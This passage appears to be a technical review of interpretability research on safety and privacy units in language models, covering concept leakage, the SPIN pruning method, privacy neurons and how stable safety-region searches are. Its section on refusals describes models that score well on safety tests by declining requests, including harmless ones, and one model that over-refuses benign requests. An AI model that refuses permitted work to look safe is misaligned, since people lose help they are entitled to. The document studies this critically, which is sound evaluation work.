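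Simai and colleagues describe this as nonlinear ICA with one observed factor. The label identifies that factor, but the theory guarantees recovery of the others only as a block, still mixed with one another. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, which is false for tubes and pneumothorax. Training may not reach perfect reconstruction or independence either. In simulations, small departures from the independence assumption made the results only slightly worse.

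*LEACE* conjectured that no efficient method can erase an attribute from arbitrary data against every nonlinear probe without destroying other information. An attribute could in principle be encrypted, so that finding it would require breaking the encryption. The newer results show that erasure can withstand the probes researchers have tried on particular datasets. They don't refute the conjecture, because it covers arbitrary data and ordinary networks presumably don't encrypt anything.

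### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models assign a named concept to every unit in one layer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes the design, in which one network predicts the concepts from the input and a second predicts the final label from those concepts. A doctor could see that a diagnosis rests on "swelling" and "fever", and correct either one. This works only if each unit carries its named concept and nothing else.

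Training does not ensure that a unit encodes only its assigned attribute. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model improves its prediction of "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the unit for "young". The unit can still be accurate. If it outputs 0.9 for young people on the team and 0.8 for other young people, both values round to 1, meaning "young", but the network that predicts "male" from the units can use the difference.

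*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a unit carries more information about the final label than the true concept does, from leakage between concepts, where a unit carries extra information about another concept. Leakage between concepts is the greater worry for a sensitive attribute, since a unit named "experience" could also reveal age. One remedy, discussed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the network that predicts the label. Rounding limits how much hidden information a unit can carry, though a model could still pass some through the concepts it gets wrong. According to the same paper, models that represent each concept by a list of numbers tend to leak more.

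*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found task leakage of 0.052 for the standard model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two richer ones, and 0.002 for a fourth. But the fourth predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so its low score doesn't show whether the concepts control the answer. Each figure also comes from a single training run. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of classifier affects how stable its leakage measure is.

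*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test. The researchers give each image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, then retrain the model. These labels contain no information about the image or its class, so a model that still classifies images well must be leaking that information through its concept units. Their own model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

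### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that information about the attribute is available, so sharing the representation is a privacy risk, but the network may not use that information. For example, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on any output, yet a probe could still decode the attribute from it perfectly.

Experiments with BERT suggest that the layer where a probe best reads an attribute is a poor guide to where the network relies on it. Linear probes read parts of speech best from BERT's earlier layers, but *LEACE* reports that erasing this information from one layer at a time harmed the model's word predictions most at layer 11, near the end.

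Erasing an attribute can supply the missing causal evidence if the experiment includes a control. Removing linear part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions left the error at 0.69, so the increase depended on which dimensions were removed. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, probably because it also removed other useful information.

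## Fairness and privacy units in language models

Training a language model to protect privacy can make it handle fairness worse. Qian and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned three chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of good replies to privacy requests. Qwen2-7B's privacy awareness, the share of privacy requests it handled appropriately, rose from 0.741 to 0.827, but its fairness awareness fell from 0.668 to 0.365. The researchers suspected that some parts of the network serve both purposes, so that changing them to improve privacy disrupts fairness. Their method SPIN ("Suppress the Privacy and faIrness coupled Neurons"), first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, looks for these parts and switches them off without any training.

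### How SPIN selects weights

SPIN's "neurons" are single weights. The method ranks them by an importance score, an estimate of how much the model's loss would change if a weight were zero. For the weight in row *i* and column *j* of a matrix *W*, the score is

*I*ᵢⱼ = average over examples of |*W*ᵢⱼ · ∂*L*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ|.

Each example is a request with an answer. The loss *L* is −ln *p*(answer | request), which is large when the model considers the answer improbable, and ∂*L*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. SPIN then goes through the following steps for each matrix:

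1. Score every weight on 1,000 fairness examples, and again on 1,000 privacy examples.
2. List the top fraction *r* of weights for each purpose.
3. Keep the weights that are on both lists. These are the coupled weights.
4. Drop any that are also in the top fraction *r* for 128 ordinary instructions, to protect the model's general abilities.
5. Set the rest to zero.

The fairness and privacy examples come from BeaverTails, a public collection of requests and answers that people labelled as safe or unsafe. Qian and colleagues searched the safe answers for keywords such as "stereotype" or "personal information" and had three annotators check the results. In the main experiments, they applied SPIN only to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. They set the fraction *r* to 5 × 10⁻⁷ for three of the four models and to 10⁻⁶ for Llama2-7B.

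At these fractions, each list contains 22 of the roughly 45 million weights (4,096 × 11,008) in one of Vicuna-7B's MLP matrices. Two random lists of 22 would share 22²/45,088,768 weights on average, or about 0.00001. Across all 96 such matrices in the model, the expected total is only about 0.001, so coincidence can't explain why the two lists overlap.

But a weight can be on both lists without being specific to fairness or privacy. The score multiplies the gradient by the weight's size, which is the same for both, and some weights affect almost everything a model writes. These weights would also rank high for unrelated subjects such as cookery or geography. Step 4 is meant to identify them, but it uses the same tiny fraction as its cutoff, so it treats a weight that ranks 23rd out of 45 million for ordinary instructions as irrelevant to them. The ordinary instructions also exclude anything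 related to safety, so step 4 can't identify weights that matter for cautious replies in general. Running steps 1 to 3 on two unrelated subjects would show how much overlap is normal.

Qian and colleagues say that SPIN suppresses about 30 of the 58.7 million weights in an MLP module of Mistral-7B. That figure is the length of one list (58.7 million × 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 29). It is an upper limit because SPIN can suppress only the shared weights, and step 4 may remove some of those.

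### What the importance score misses

The score is a first-order approximation that treats the loss as a straight line between the weight's current value and zero. Under this approximation, setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss by −*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*. This works well for small changes but can fail for large ones. If the loss is ½(*w* − 0.9)² and *w* is 1, the gradient is 0.1, so the predicted effect of removing the weight is a 0.1 drop in the loss, but the loss actually rises by 0.4, from 0.005 to 0.405.

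The absolute value also hides whether removing a weight would help or harm. SPIN deletes the weights that most affect the probability of good answers about fairness and privacy, and the model's answers then improve. We would expect the answers to get worse if those weights had been helping. If they had been harming the answers instead, a score that kept its sign might have revealed this.

SPIN also worked when Qian and colleagues replaced the good answers with bad ones, such as unfair replies to unfair questions. Fine-tuning on such data would damage a model, but SPIN improved both fairness and privacy awareness in the three models they tested. They explain that SPIN uses the examples only to locate weights, not to teach the model how to reply. The result also suggests that the selected weights respond to sensitive subjects whether the reply is good or bad.

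Other researchers have located bias in whole neurons. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) compares neurons' responses to pairs of prompts that differ in a demographic attribute. In models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, switching off five neurons substantially changed biased replies, and switching off 40 preserved 99.49% of performance on general benchmarks. The project's next step is a signed score to separate neurons that amplify bias from those that regulate it, which SPIN's score can't do. *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution* (2026) first identifies words that trigger stereotypes, then attributes the biased behaviour to neurons with integrated gradients, which avoid the straight-line assumption by averaging the gradient along the path from zero to the neuron's value.

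### Results against fine-tuning

Qian and colleagues compared SPIN with several kinds of fine-tuning, including LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights. They trained on equal numbers of fairness and privacy examples to give fine-tuning a fair chance of improving both kinds of awareness. The table gives fairness awareness first and privacy awareness second.

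| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.668, 0.741 | 0.542, 0.790 | 0.445, 0.766 | 0.750, 0.845 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.623, 0.664 | 0.557, 0.779 | 0.506, 0.747 | 0.634, 0.715 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.550, 0.376 | 0.405, 0.530 | 0.386, 0.487 | 0.578, 0.441 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.739, 0.750 | 0.548, 0.676 | 0.577, 0.616 | 0.775, 0.843 |

SPIN raised fairness and privacy awareness in every model, while every kind of fine-tuning lowered fairness awareness in every model. With SPIN, Qwen2-7B improved by 8 percentage points on fairness and 10 on privacy, but Mistral-7B gained only about 1 point on fairness. Full fine-tuning scored higher than SPIN on privacy awareness in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

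Fine-tuning lowered fairness awareness even though half of the examples showed fair replies, and in Llama2-7B it lowered privacy awareness as well. One explanation is that the BeaverTails answers, though labelled safe, were less careful than the answers these chat models already gave. If so, the comparison would show that this dataset is poor for fine-tuning, not that fine-tuning can't improve fairness and privacy together.

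SPIN did little damage to the models' general abilities. Qwen2-7B's average on six benchmarks went from 0.539 to 0.545. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose slightly from 6.44 to 6.51. SPIN also worked with as few as 100 examples.

As a control, Qian and colleagues set randomly chosen weights to zero, which didn't reliably improve both scores. This shows that the choice of weights matters, but it is a weak control because removing a couple of dozen random weights from a matrix of 45 million would hardly affect anything. To test whether the coupling matters, we could remove weights that rank high for fairness but not privacy, or the reverse. If that also improved both scores, the benefit wouldn't depend on the weights being coupled.

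The researchers also tried ranking the weights with Wanda and SparseGPT, two methods for shrinking models. Wanda multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input and ignores the gradient. Both methods improved fairness and privacy awareness, though less than the importance score. This fits the idea that many of the selected weights are simply influential.

The benefit depends on removing very few weights. In Qwen2-7B, performance improved slightly as *r* rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, then generally declined. Above 10⁻⁵, general abilities grew steadily worse. Removing weights only from the attention blocks, where the model combines information from different tokens, made almost no difference. Qian and colleagues used these experiments to help choose their settings, so the main result for Qwen2-7B may somewhat overstate the benefit.

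They then repeated the experiment with privacy and safety, measuring safety as the share of requests for toxic content that a model handled appropriately. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B for privacy alone lowered its safety score from 0.672 to 0.450, and fine-tuning it on both kinds of examples lowered the score to 0.414. SPIN raised safety to 0.719 and privacy awareness to 0.816. It also improved both scores in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

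Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that removing coupled weights can resolve other conflicts too. But a model can do well on all three tests by declining to answer, so we would expect the same results if SPIN just makes a model more cautious.

### Whether refusals explain the gains

A model that refused every request would score close to 1 for both fairness and privacy awareness. Nearly all the test requests are ones a model should decline or answer with care, and the judge, a language model called MD-Judge, can accept a bare refusal. When asked who lived at a certain address, the modified Qwen2-7B said it couldn't assist, which counted as appropriate.

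Extra refusals could match SPIN's scores even if they were given without regard to whether a request was harmful. The original Qwen2-7B failed on 33.2% of fairness requests and 25.9% of privacy requests. If a filter replaced a random 25% of its fairness replies and 40% of its privacy replies with refusals, and the judge accepted them all, the scores would rise to about 0.75 and 0.845, the same as with SPIN.

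There is some evidence that this is part of the explanation. Qian and colleagues counted phrases in Qwen2-7B's replies and found that "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" became more common after SPIN. But phrases such as "is a stereotype" also became more common, and some replies improved without being refusals. For example, when asked whether women are less intelligent than men, the original model cited a disputed study that favoured men, while the modified model answered no and explained that there was no evidence for the claim.

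The sample replies suggest another possible explanation. When asked for an actor's home address, the original model added its own question to the user's message and then answered it. Chat models often do this when the prompt lacks the markers that show where the user's message ends. If the tests left out these markers, the original scores would understate how well the models behave in normal use, and part of SPIN's effect could be to make the models act more like assistants again.

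Qian and colleagues distinguish sensitivity, where a model refuses anything that touches on a sensitive subject, from awareness, where it recognises the actual problem. They acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to tell the two apart. A partial test is to ask harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to look up a company's public address. They report no such test, and their general benchmarks are no substitute because they consist largely of reading, reasoning and knowledge questions that a model has little reason to refuse.

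*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows why tests need both harmful and harmless requests. Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash accepted every harmless request but refused only 36% of the harmful ones. InternLM3-8B refused 81% of the harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones than other models did. On a test made up only of harmful requests, InternLM3-8B would look much better, and its refusals of harmless requests would go unmeasured.

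### The argument from information theory

Qian and colleagues support SPIN with a theorem about mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Let (*X*, *Z*₁) be the model's internal representation of a fairness request and (*Y*, *Z*₂) its representation of a privacy request, where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the coupled parts. The chain rule for mutual information gives

*I*[(*X*, *Z*₁); (*Y*, *Z*₂)] − *I*[*X*; *Y*] = *I*[*Z*₁; *Y* | *X*] + *I*[*Z*₂; *X* | *Y*] + *I*[*Z*₁; *Z*₂ | *X*, *Y*].

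A term such as *I*[*Z*₁; *Y* | *X*] is the information that *Z*₁ and *Y* share once we know *X*. None of the three terms on the right can be negative, and the theorem assumes that the last is positive, so dropping *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ must reduce the mutual information.

The theorem is correct, but it only covers dropping variables while leaving the others unchanged. Setting a weight to zero changes how the network computes its variables, which can increase the mutual information. For example, suppose requests come in pairs, one about fairness and one about privacy, that are either both long or both short. Let *c* be 1 if they are long, and let *e* be 1 if a request names a person. Half of the pairs are long, and each request has an independent 50% chance of naming a person.

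Suppose a neuron computes *c* + *we*, with *w* = 1. Its value on one request then gives 0.25 bits of information about its value on the other. If we remove the weight by setting *w* to zero, the neuron outputs *c* for both requests, so its two values are always equal and the information shared between the representations rises fourfold, to one bit.

Lower mutual information also does not guarantee better replies, since a network that ignored its input would have no mutual information. Evidence for SPIN's effect on behaviour therefore has to come from the experiments.

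Qian and colleagues did check whether SPIN lowers the dependence between the two kinds of representation. They used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they treat as a stand-in for mutual information because the latter is hard to estimate when there are many variables. For *n* pairs, the estimate is

HSIC = tr(*K*ₓ *H* *K*ᵧ *H*) / (*n* − 1)².

Each entry of the table *K*ₓ is the similarity between the representations of two fairness requests, from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. *K*ᵧ is the same kind of table for privacy requests. The matrix *H* subtracts averages, and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal of the result. The estimate is high if similar fairness requests tend to be paired with similar privacy requests.

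This makes sense for data that come in natural pairs, such as the height and weight of the same person. But the fairness and privacy requests come from two separate lists, and nothing connects the tenth request on one with the tenth on the other. The paper's appendix gives the formula and the similarity function but no rule for pairing the requests. If the pairing is arbitrary, HSIC has no real dependence to measure.

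The estimate can still fall. If we average it over every possible way of pairing the two lists, the result is exactly

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (*n* − 1),

where *a* is the average similarity between two different fairness requests and *b* is the same for privacy requests. With 201 requests on each list, the average estimate is 0.00125 when *a* and *b* are both 0.5, but only 0.0008 when both are 0.6. That is a fall of 36%, and it happens only because the requests on each list have become more alike.

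SPIN lowered the estimate in all four models. Qian and colleagues interpret this as successful decoupling, but it could also mean that the modified models represent many different requests similarly because they are about to refuse them in similar ways. Shuffling one of the lists many times and repeating the calculation each time would help distinguish these explanations. If the drop is just as large after shuffling, it is unrelated to any link between fairness and privacy.

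### The coupling index across released models

*DeepSight* is a toolkit that tests models' behaviour and examines their internals. Several of SPIN's developers worked on it. The toolkit turns SPIN's search for shared weights into a coupling index, where a lower value means less overlap between the fairness and privacy weights. Zhang and colleagues computed the index for several released models and compared it with a safety score averaged over benchmarks.

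GLM-4.5-Air had the best (lowest) index in the comparison, −16.51, but its safety score was only 66.44%. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had higher safety scores despite weaker indexes of around −14.95. If separate weights made models safer, lower indexes should tend to go with higher safety scores, but the opposite was true among these three models.

The reported index values are negative, but the share of weights that are coupled can't be, so the index is presumably a logarithm. At SPIN's usual cut-off, each list contains 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the weights. If the two lists were identical, the natural logarithm of the coupled share would be −14.5, the highest value possible. The reported figures would fit this formula, with −14.95 meaning that the lists share about 64% of their weights and −16.51 meaning about 14%. If this guess at the formula is right, the gap between the models is large.

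Even a large gap might reflect differences in model architecture. GLM-4.5-Air is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B send every token through the same large MLP blocks. If fairness and privacy requests passed through different small blocks, they would share fewer important weights, regardless of what the model had learned about either subject.

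Zhang and colleagues propose that GLM-4.5-Air has learned to keep fairness and privacy separate but does not yet behave safely as a result, while in other models strong fine-tuning masks their entanglement. To support the masking claim, they would need to measure the same model before and after fine-tuning and find that its safety score rose while its coupling stayed high. They measured each finished model only once, and the models differ in size, design and training data. The results fit just as well with the simpler view that the index has little to do with overall safety.

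There is good reason to expect a weak relationship, because the overall score includes benchmarks on medical errors and other false statements, which have little to do with fairness or privacy. A better test would compare the index with how well each model handles fairness and privacy requests.

A low index does not imply distinct, orthogonal representations (ones that lie along directions at right angles), although Zhang and colleagues also describe it as a sign of them. Two separate sets of weights can add to the same direction in the residual stream, the running total that later layers take as input. The network would then have mixed the two factors even though no single weight is used for both, and the index could still be as low as possible.

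### Distances that depend on the scale of activations

*DeepSight* also measures the distance between a model's average activation for safe requests and its average activation for harmful ones. This separation score was 2,998.57 for Gemma-3-27B and 1.89 for Mistral-Small-24B.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Gemma's groups are too far apart, so the model handles borderline cases poorly, and that Mistral's are too close together, so it fails to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones. They link Gemma's wide separation to a score of 39.87% on a test of medical hallucinations, and Mistral's narrow separation to a score of 26.74% on Flames, a safety benchmark.

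However, they describe no adjustment for the overall size of each model's activations. If we multiplied every activation in Mistral-Small by 1,000 and divided the weights that read them by 1,000, the model would behave exactly as before, but its separation score would be 1,890. Gemma models multiply their input representations by the square root of the layer width, so large numbers in them are unsurprising. We can't tell from these distances which model separates the groups better.

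The distance between groups should be compared with the spread within each group. Two groups 3,000 apart overlap heavily if their members typically lie 3,000 from their own group's average, while groups 1.89 apart are easy to separate if that typical distance is 0.1. A linear probe tested on new requests would also give a result that doesn't depend on scale.

A comparison within Gemma is more informative, because a ratio of two distances doesn't depend on their scale. The distance from Gemma's safe requests to its borderline ones was 3,893.43, which is 1.3 times the distance from its safe requests to its harmful ones. This suggests that Gemma places borderline requests far from safe ones, but testing whether that causes mistakes would require changing the distance and seeing whether the answers change.

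### Neurons that help a model reveal personal data

"Privacy neuron" has another meaning in research on memorised data. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, looked for whole neurons that help a model recall personal details and so make it more likely to reveal them. In SPIN, a privacy weight affects how a model replies to a request for private information. The two searches could therefore both succeed on the same model and find entirely different units.

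The researchers fine-tuned three models on 4,434 invented English texts, each with a person's name, job, email address and phone number. They then asked the models for these details in English, Chinese, Spanish, German, Japanese and French. They measured leakage by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each token of the correct answer 1 if it is the model's first choice, ½ if it is the second, and so on. The models leaked personal data in all six languages. Switching off neurons found with an earlier, English-only method reduced leakage by 23.2% in English, but by only 10.0–13.8% in the other languages.

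To find neurons that matter in every language, Dong and colleagues used integrated gradients. For a neuron with activation β, the score is

β × (average of ∂*P*/∂*w* as the activation *w* rises from 0 to β),

where *P* is the probability that the model outputs the private answer. This equals the fall in probability that would follow from switching off that neuron alone, apart from a small error because the researchers average over 20 steps. Unlike SPIN's score, it keeps its sign and handles curved relationships. In the earlier example, where the straight-line estimate had the wrong sign, it would give the right answer.

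The search selects neurons that score at least a tenth as high as the top neuron on a large share of the prompts. A neuron is universal if the search selects it in all six languages, and language-specific if the search selects it in only some. Even a neuron shared by five languages therefore counts as language-specific. LLaMA 3.1-8B had 1,754 universal neurons and between 327 and 412 language-specific neurons for each language.

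The table shows the effect of switching off 2,000 of the selected neurons or 2,000 random ones. The figures are mean reciprocal ranks averaged over the six languages, so lower values mean less leakage.

| Model | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.592 | 0.477 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.623 | 0.489 | 0.576 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 0.626 | 0.539 | 0.578 |

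The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but switching off random neurons still produced 35% of the full reduction in Qwen2.5-7B, 40% in LLaMA 3.1-8B and 56% in LLaMA 3.2-3B. For Japanese prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, switching off random neurons lowered the score from 0.607 to 0.562, while switching off the selected ones lowered it only to 0.583. Random neurons may have this much effect partly because Dong and colleagues study the prompts on which the models leaked most, and almost any disturbance is likely to lower a score that starts near its peak.

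Random neurons are also a weak comparison because most of the selected neurons are in the last few layers, where a neuron affects the next word more directly. Random neurons from the same layers would be a better comparison. Another useful test would check whether the selected neurons are needed for harmless facts about the same people, such as their hobbies. If they are, they store or retrieve what the model learned in fine-tuning, whether or not it is private.

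Switching off the universal neurons reduced leakage more than switching off the neurons specific to the prompt's language. In LLaMA 3.1-8B, the leakage score fell from 0.590 to 0.471 with the universal neurons off and to 0.555 with the language-specific neurons off. But there are nearly five times as many universal neurons. The reduction per neuron was about 1.4 times as large for the language-specific neurons, and about three times as large in the other two models. This comparison is rough because the effects of switching off individual neurons don't simply add up, but it gives little support to the idea that a universal neuron matters more than a language-specific one.

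Dong and colleagues also traced how private answers emerge across layers. They applied the model's final output step to earlier layers to see how highly each ranked the correct tokens. In LLaMA 3.1-8B, the ranking began to improve around layer 14 of 32 in every language, about where the activations for English and the other languages were most alike. The languages diverged from about layer 28. The correct tokens ended up ranked higher for English prompts in the cases that leaked most in English, and higher for prompts in other languages in the cases that leaked most in those languages.

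The researchers interpret this as a shared stage followed by a language-specific one. The similarity of the activations independently supports the shared stage. The final divergence arises partly because the researchers chose the prompts with the highest final scores in English, which ensures that English comes out ahead in the last layer.

Switching off both kinds of neuron as a defence lowered the average score in LLaMA 3.1-8B from 0.60 to 0.46 but raised perplexity by 12%. The English-only method lowered the score to 0.53. A score of 0.46 is still high, since a model that always ranked the correct token second would score 0.5. Someone who could see the model's top few choices for each token could recover many of the details.

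## Whether repeated searches find the same safety units

SPIN's developers searched for coupled weights with one collection of fairness and privacy requests. If another collection had produced different weights, it would be hard to argue that the first weights were where the model handles fairness and privacy. Li and colleagues checked for this problem in several methods for finding a model's safety region, repeating each search with ten datasets and measuring how much the results overlapped.

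### Three criteria and four search methods

Li and colleagues propose that a meaningful safety region should meet three criteria:

- Reliability: changing or protecting the region changes how the model handles safety-related requests.
- Locality: doing so leaves the model's other abilities alone.
- Convergent identifiability: searches with different safety datasets arrive at the same region, even when each dataset covers a different kind of harm.

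Earlier researchers had partly checked the first two, but nobody had checked the third. The four tested methods use units of very different sizes. SNIP and Wanda score single weights and count as one method here because the same earlier paper applied both to safety. SNIP estimates a weight's effect on the loss, as SPIN does, and Wanda estimates its effect on the output. SafeNeuron scores whole rows and columns of the weight matrices and keeps those that rank high for every harmful request in the dataset. NLSR first makes the model safer with LoRA fine-tuning, then keeps the largest of the added weights. SafeLayer identifies consecutive layers in the middle of the model.

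For each method, one of the ten datasets came from the method's original paper. The other nine were samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of requests and answers sorted by type and severity of harm. Depending on the method, each dataset held between 100 and 2,000 examples. If *S*₀ to *S*₉ are the sets of units that the ten searches select, the overlap is

IoU = |*S*₀ ∩ *S*₁ ∩ … ∩ *S*₉| / |*S*₀ ∪ *S*₁ ∪ … ∪ *S*₉|,

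the number of units that every search selects divided by the number that at least one selects. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Li and colleagues also ran each search on ordinary instructions to find a utility region. They then removed those units from all ten safety regions and recomputed the overlap. The table gives the range over the models and cut-offs they tried.

| Method | Unit | IoU | IoU without utility units |
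|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column of a matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weight added by LoRA | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Run of layers | Not located | Not located |

Wanda's overlap is the highest, partly because its score includes the weight's size, which is the same for every dataset. A large weight therefore has an advantage in all ten searches.

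NLSR's lowest figure, 0.01, came from Mistral-7B. All ten of NLSR's datasets came from the same collection, so a different data source can't explain it. One possible cause is the choice of unit. LoRA stores its changes to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, *BA*, and replacing *B* with *BM* and *A* with *M*⁻¹*A* leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix *M*. Two training runs could therefore make identical changes to the model and still have different large entries in *A* and *B*. This is the linear mixing that identifiability theorems often leave undetermined. But the same method gave 0.39 on Llama-3-8B and 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B, so this can't be the whole explanation.

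SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first gave consistent results. It compares a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, layer by layer, and the two kinds of request started to diverge at about the same depth with all ten datasets. The second stage is meant to set the exact range of layers by counting how many harmless but harmful-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refuses. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original refusal counts, for which the evaluation code was unavailable. They wrote their own evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge and tried three sets of questions, which led to different layers. The judge agreed closely with a human rater, so it is probably not the cause. The results are evidence that these models start to distinguish harmful requests in their middle layers, but this falls well short of showing that those layers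 are a safety region.

### What the fall after removing utility units means

In SafeNeuron, the overlap (IoU) between searches on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.62 to 0.16 when the utility units were removed. IoU falls only if the removal takes out a larger share of the units that every search selected than of the units that only some selected. The units that every search selected were therefore more likely to be utility units.

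Out of every 100 neurons that at least one search selected, 62 were in all ten regions and 38 were not. For the overlap to fall to 0.16 after removing the neurons also found for ordinary instructions, at most about 7 of the 62 can remain, even if all 38 of the others stay. So at least 88% of the neurons that SafeNeuron found every time were also among the neurons it found for ordinary instructions.

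This result is more damaging to SafeNeuron than the low overlap is. The method found a fairly stable set of neurons, but most of them appear to be general-purpose. Its selection rule probably favours such neurons, because a neuron that ranks high for all 200 harmful requests may well rank high for almost any text. Li and colleagues point out that a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, so some sharing between safety and utility is unavoidable.

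### How ten good searches can have a low overlap

Ten nearly perfect searches can have an overlap of only 0.6, because the ten-set IoU counts a unit as shared only if every search finds it. Suppose a model has a fixed safety region, and each search independently finds each member with 95% probability and nothing else. Two searches share 0.95² of the region and together find 1 − 0.05² of it, so their IoU is 0.9025/0.9975, or 0.90. Ten searches share 0.95¹⁰ of the region, or 0.60, and together find almost all of it, so their IoU is 0.60.

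The result also depends on how the searches err. In each row of the next table, a search finds 95% of the true region on average.

| Kind of error | IoU of two searches | IoU of ten searches |
|---|---|---|
| Each member has a 5% chance of being missed | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The same, but a random outsider replaces each missed member | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 90% of members are always found, the rest half the time | 0.95 | 0.90 |

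The middle row is the closest to SNIP and Wanda, which keep a fixed percentage of the weights, so every weight they miss is replaced by another. Fairly accurate searches for a real region could produce SNIP's overlaps of 0.28 to 0.46. These overlaps are also far above chance, since ten random lists of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common. The third row shows what a ten-set figure can add to a pairwise one. The ten-set figure is close to the share of units found every time, so a high value would have been strong evidence for a stable core.

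Li and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of regions and how the overlap shrinks as datasets are added. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, with utility units removed, adding the last of the nine sampled datasets as the tenth set reduced the overlap by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order and added the original dataset last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. The original dataset came from a different source, and its region overlapped less with each of the other regions than any two of those did with each other. They conclude that the regions diverge as the datasets become less alike.

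That is right, but the source of the data explains only a small part of the disagreement. The final overlap was 0.19 in either order. If the percentages are relative, as they seem to be, the nine similar datasets had an overlap of only about 0.25 before the original one was added. A fall of 3.3% also does not mean that the overlap had stabilized, because twenty more falls of that size would halve it.

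*NeST* (2026), which introduces a method for fine-tuning only a model's safety neurons, reports that the neurons selected with two different harmful datasets overlapped by more than 90% for most models. This is compatible with the results above because it compares only two sets. If misses are random, a pairwise overlap of 0.90 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.6 across ten sets, which is what SafeNeuron and Wanda achieved before utility units were removed. The two searches also used the same harmless prompts for comparison, which makes agreement more likely. In another test, where only the probe's random seed changed, the overlap was 90.5% and 87.6% for two Llama models. High overlap is unsurprising here because the probe was a logistic regression, which usually settles on nearly the same answer whatever the seed.

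### Whether there should be one region at all

Convergent identifiability assumes that a model has a single safety region. A model with one unit for privacy requests, another for violence and a third for fraud would be disentangled but would still fail the test, because searches using a violence dataset and a fraud dataset would correctly find different units.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises standard searches for assuming that a model processes every example in a dataset the same way. The searches average their scores over all the examples and return one answer, so they can't show whether the model processes some examples differently. Two datasets that mix examples of violence and fraud in different proportions could therefore give different averages, even if the model's units stayed the same.

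Li and colleagues tested whether subject matter affects the regions found, using datasets that each covered one kind of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar requests tended to give more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda results are what we would expect if different harms involve partly different weights, but the five datasets form only ten pairs. Each dataset appears in four of those pairs, so one unusual dataset could produce much of the pattern.

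The researchers suggest three explanations for the lack of convergence. The parts of the network responsible for safety may be spread out and change with the input. They may occupy a region without a precise boundary. Or other neurons may take over if the first ones are disturbed, so that no fixed set is essential. The results for different cut-offs fit the second explanation fairly well. On Llama-2-7B, SNIP's overlap rose from 0.29 when it kept the top 1% of weights to 0.42 when it kept the top 9%, as would happen if many weights that narrowly missed one list had made it onto another.

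They describe their study as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, and don't claim to refute the benefits that earlier papers reported. The datasets are mostly English, the models have at most 13 billion parameters, and the study examines weights but not activations. The most important gap is that IoU compares only which weights each region contains. Two regions with few weights in common might still do the same job, and researchers studying much smaller networks have found that this happens easily.

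### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues analysed their XOR network, described in the first section, in two ways. One was to look for circuits, meaning sub-networks that reproduce the behaviour on their own, and try to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The other was to write down an algorithm for XOR and look for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if setting them to new values changed the output exactly as changing the step would change the algorithm's answer.

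They found four kinds of non-uniqueness:

- Several circuits did the job. There were 85 with perfect accuracy.
- A single circuit had several consistent readings as logic gates, about 536 on average.
- Several algorithms matched the network. They tried two by hand, and both matched perfectly.
- A single algorithm matched in several places. The two algorithms had 159 perfect matches between them.

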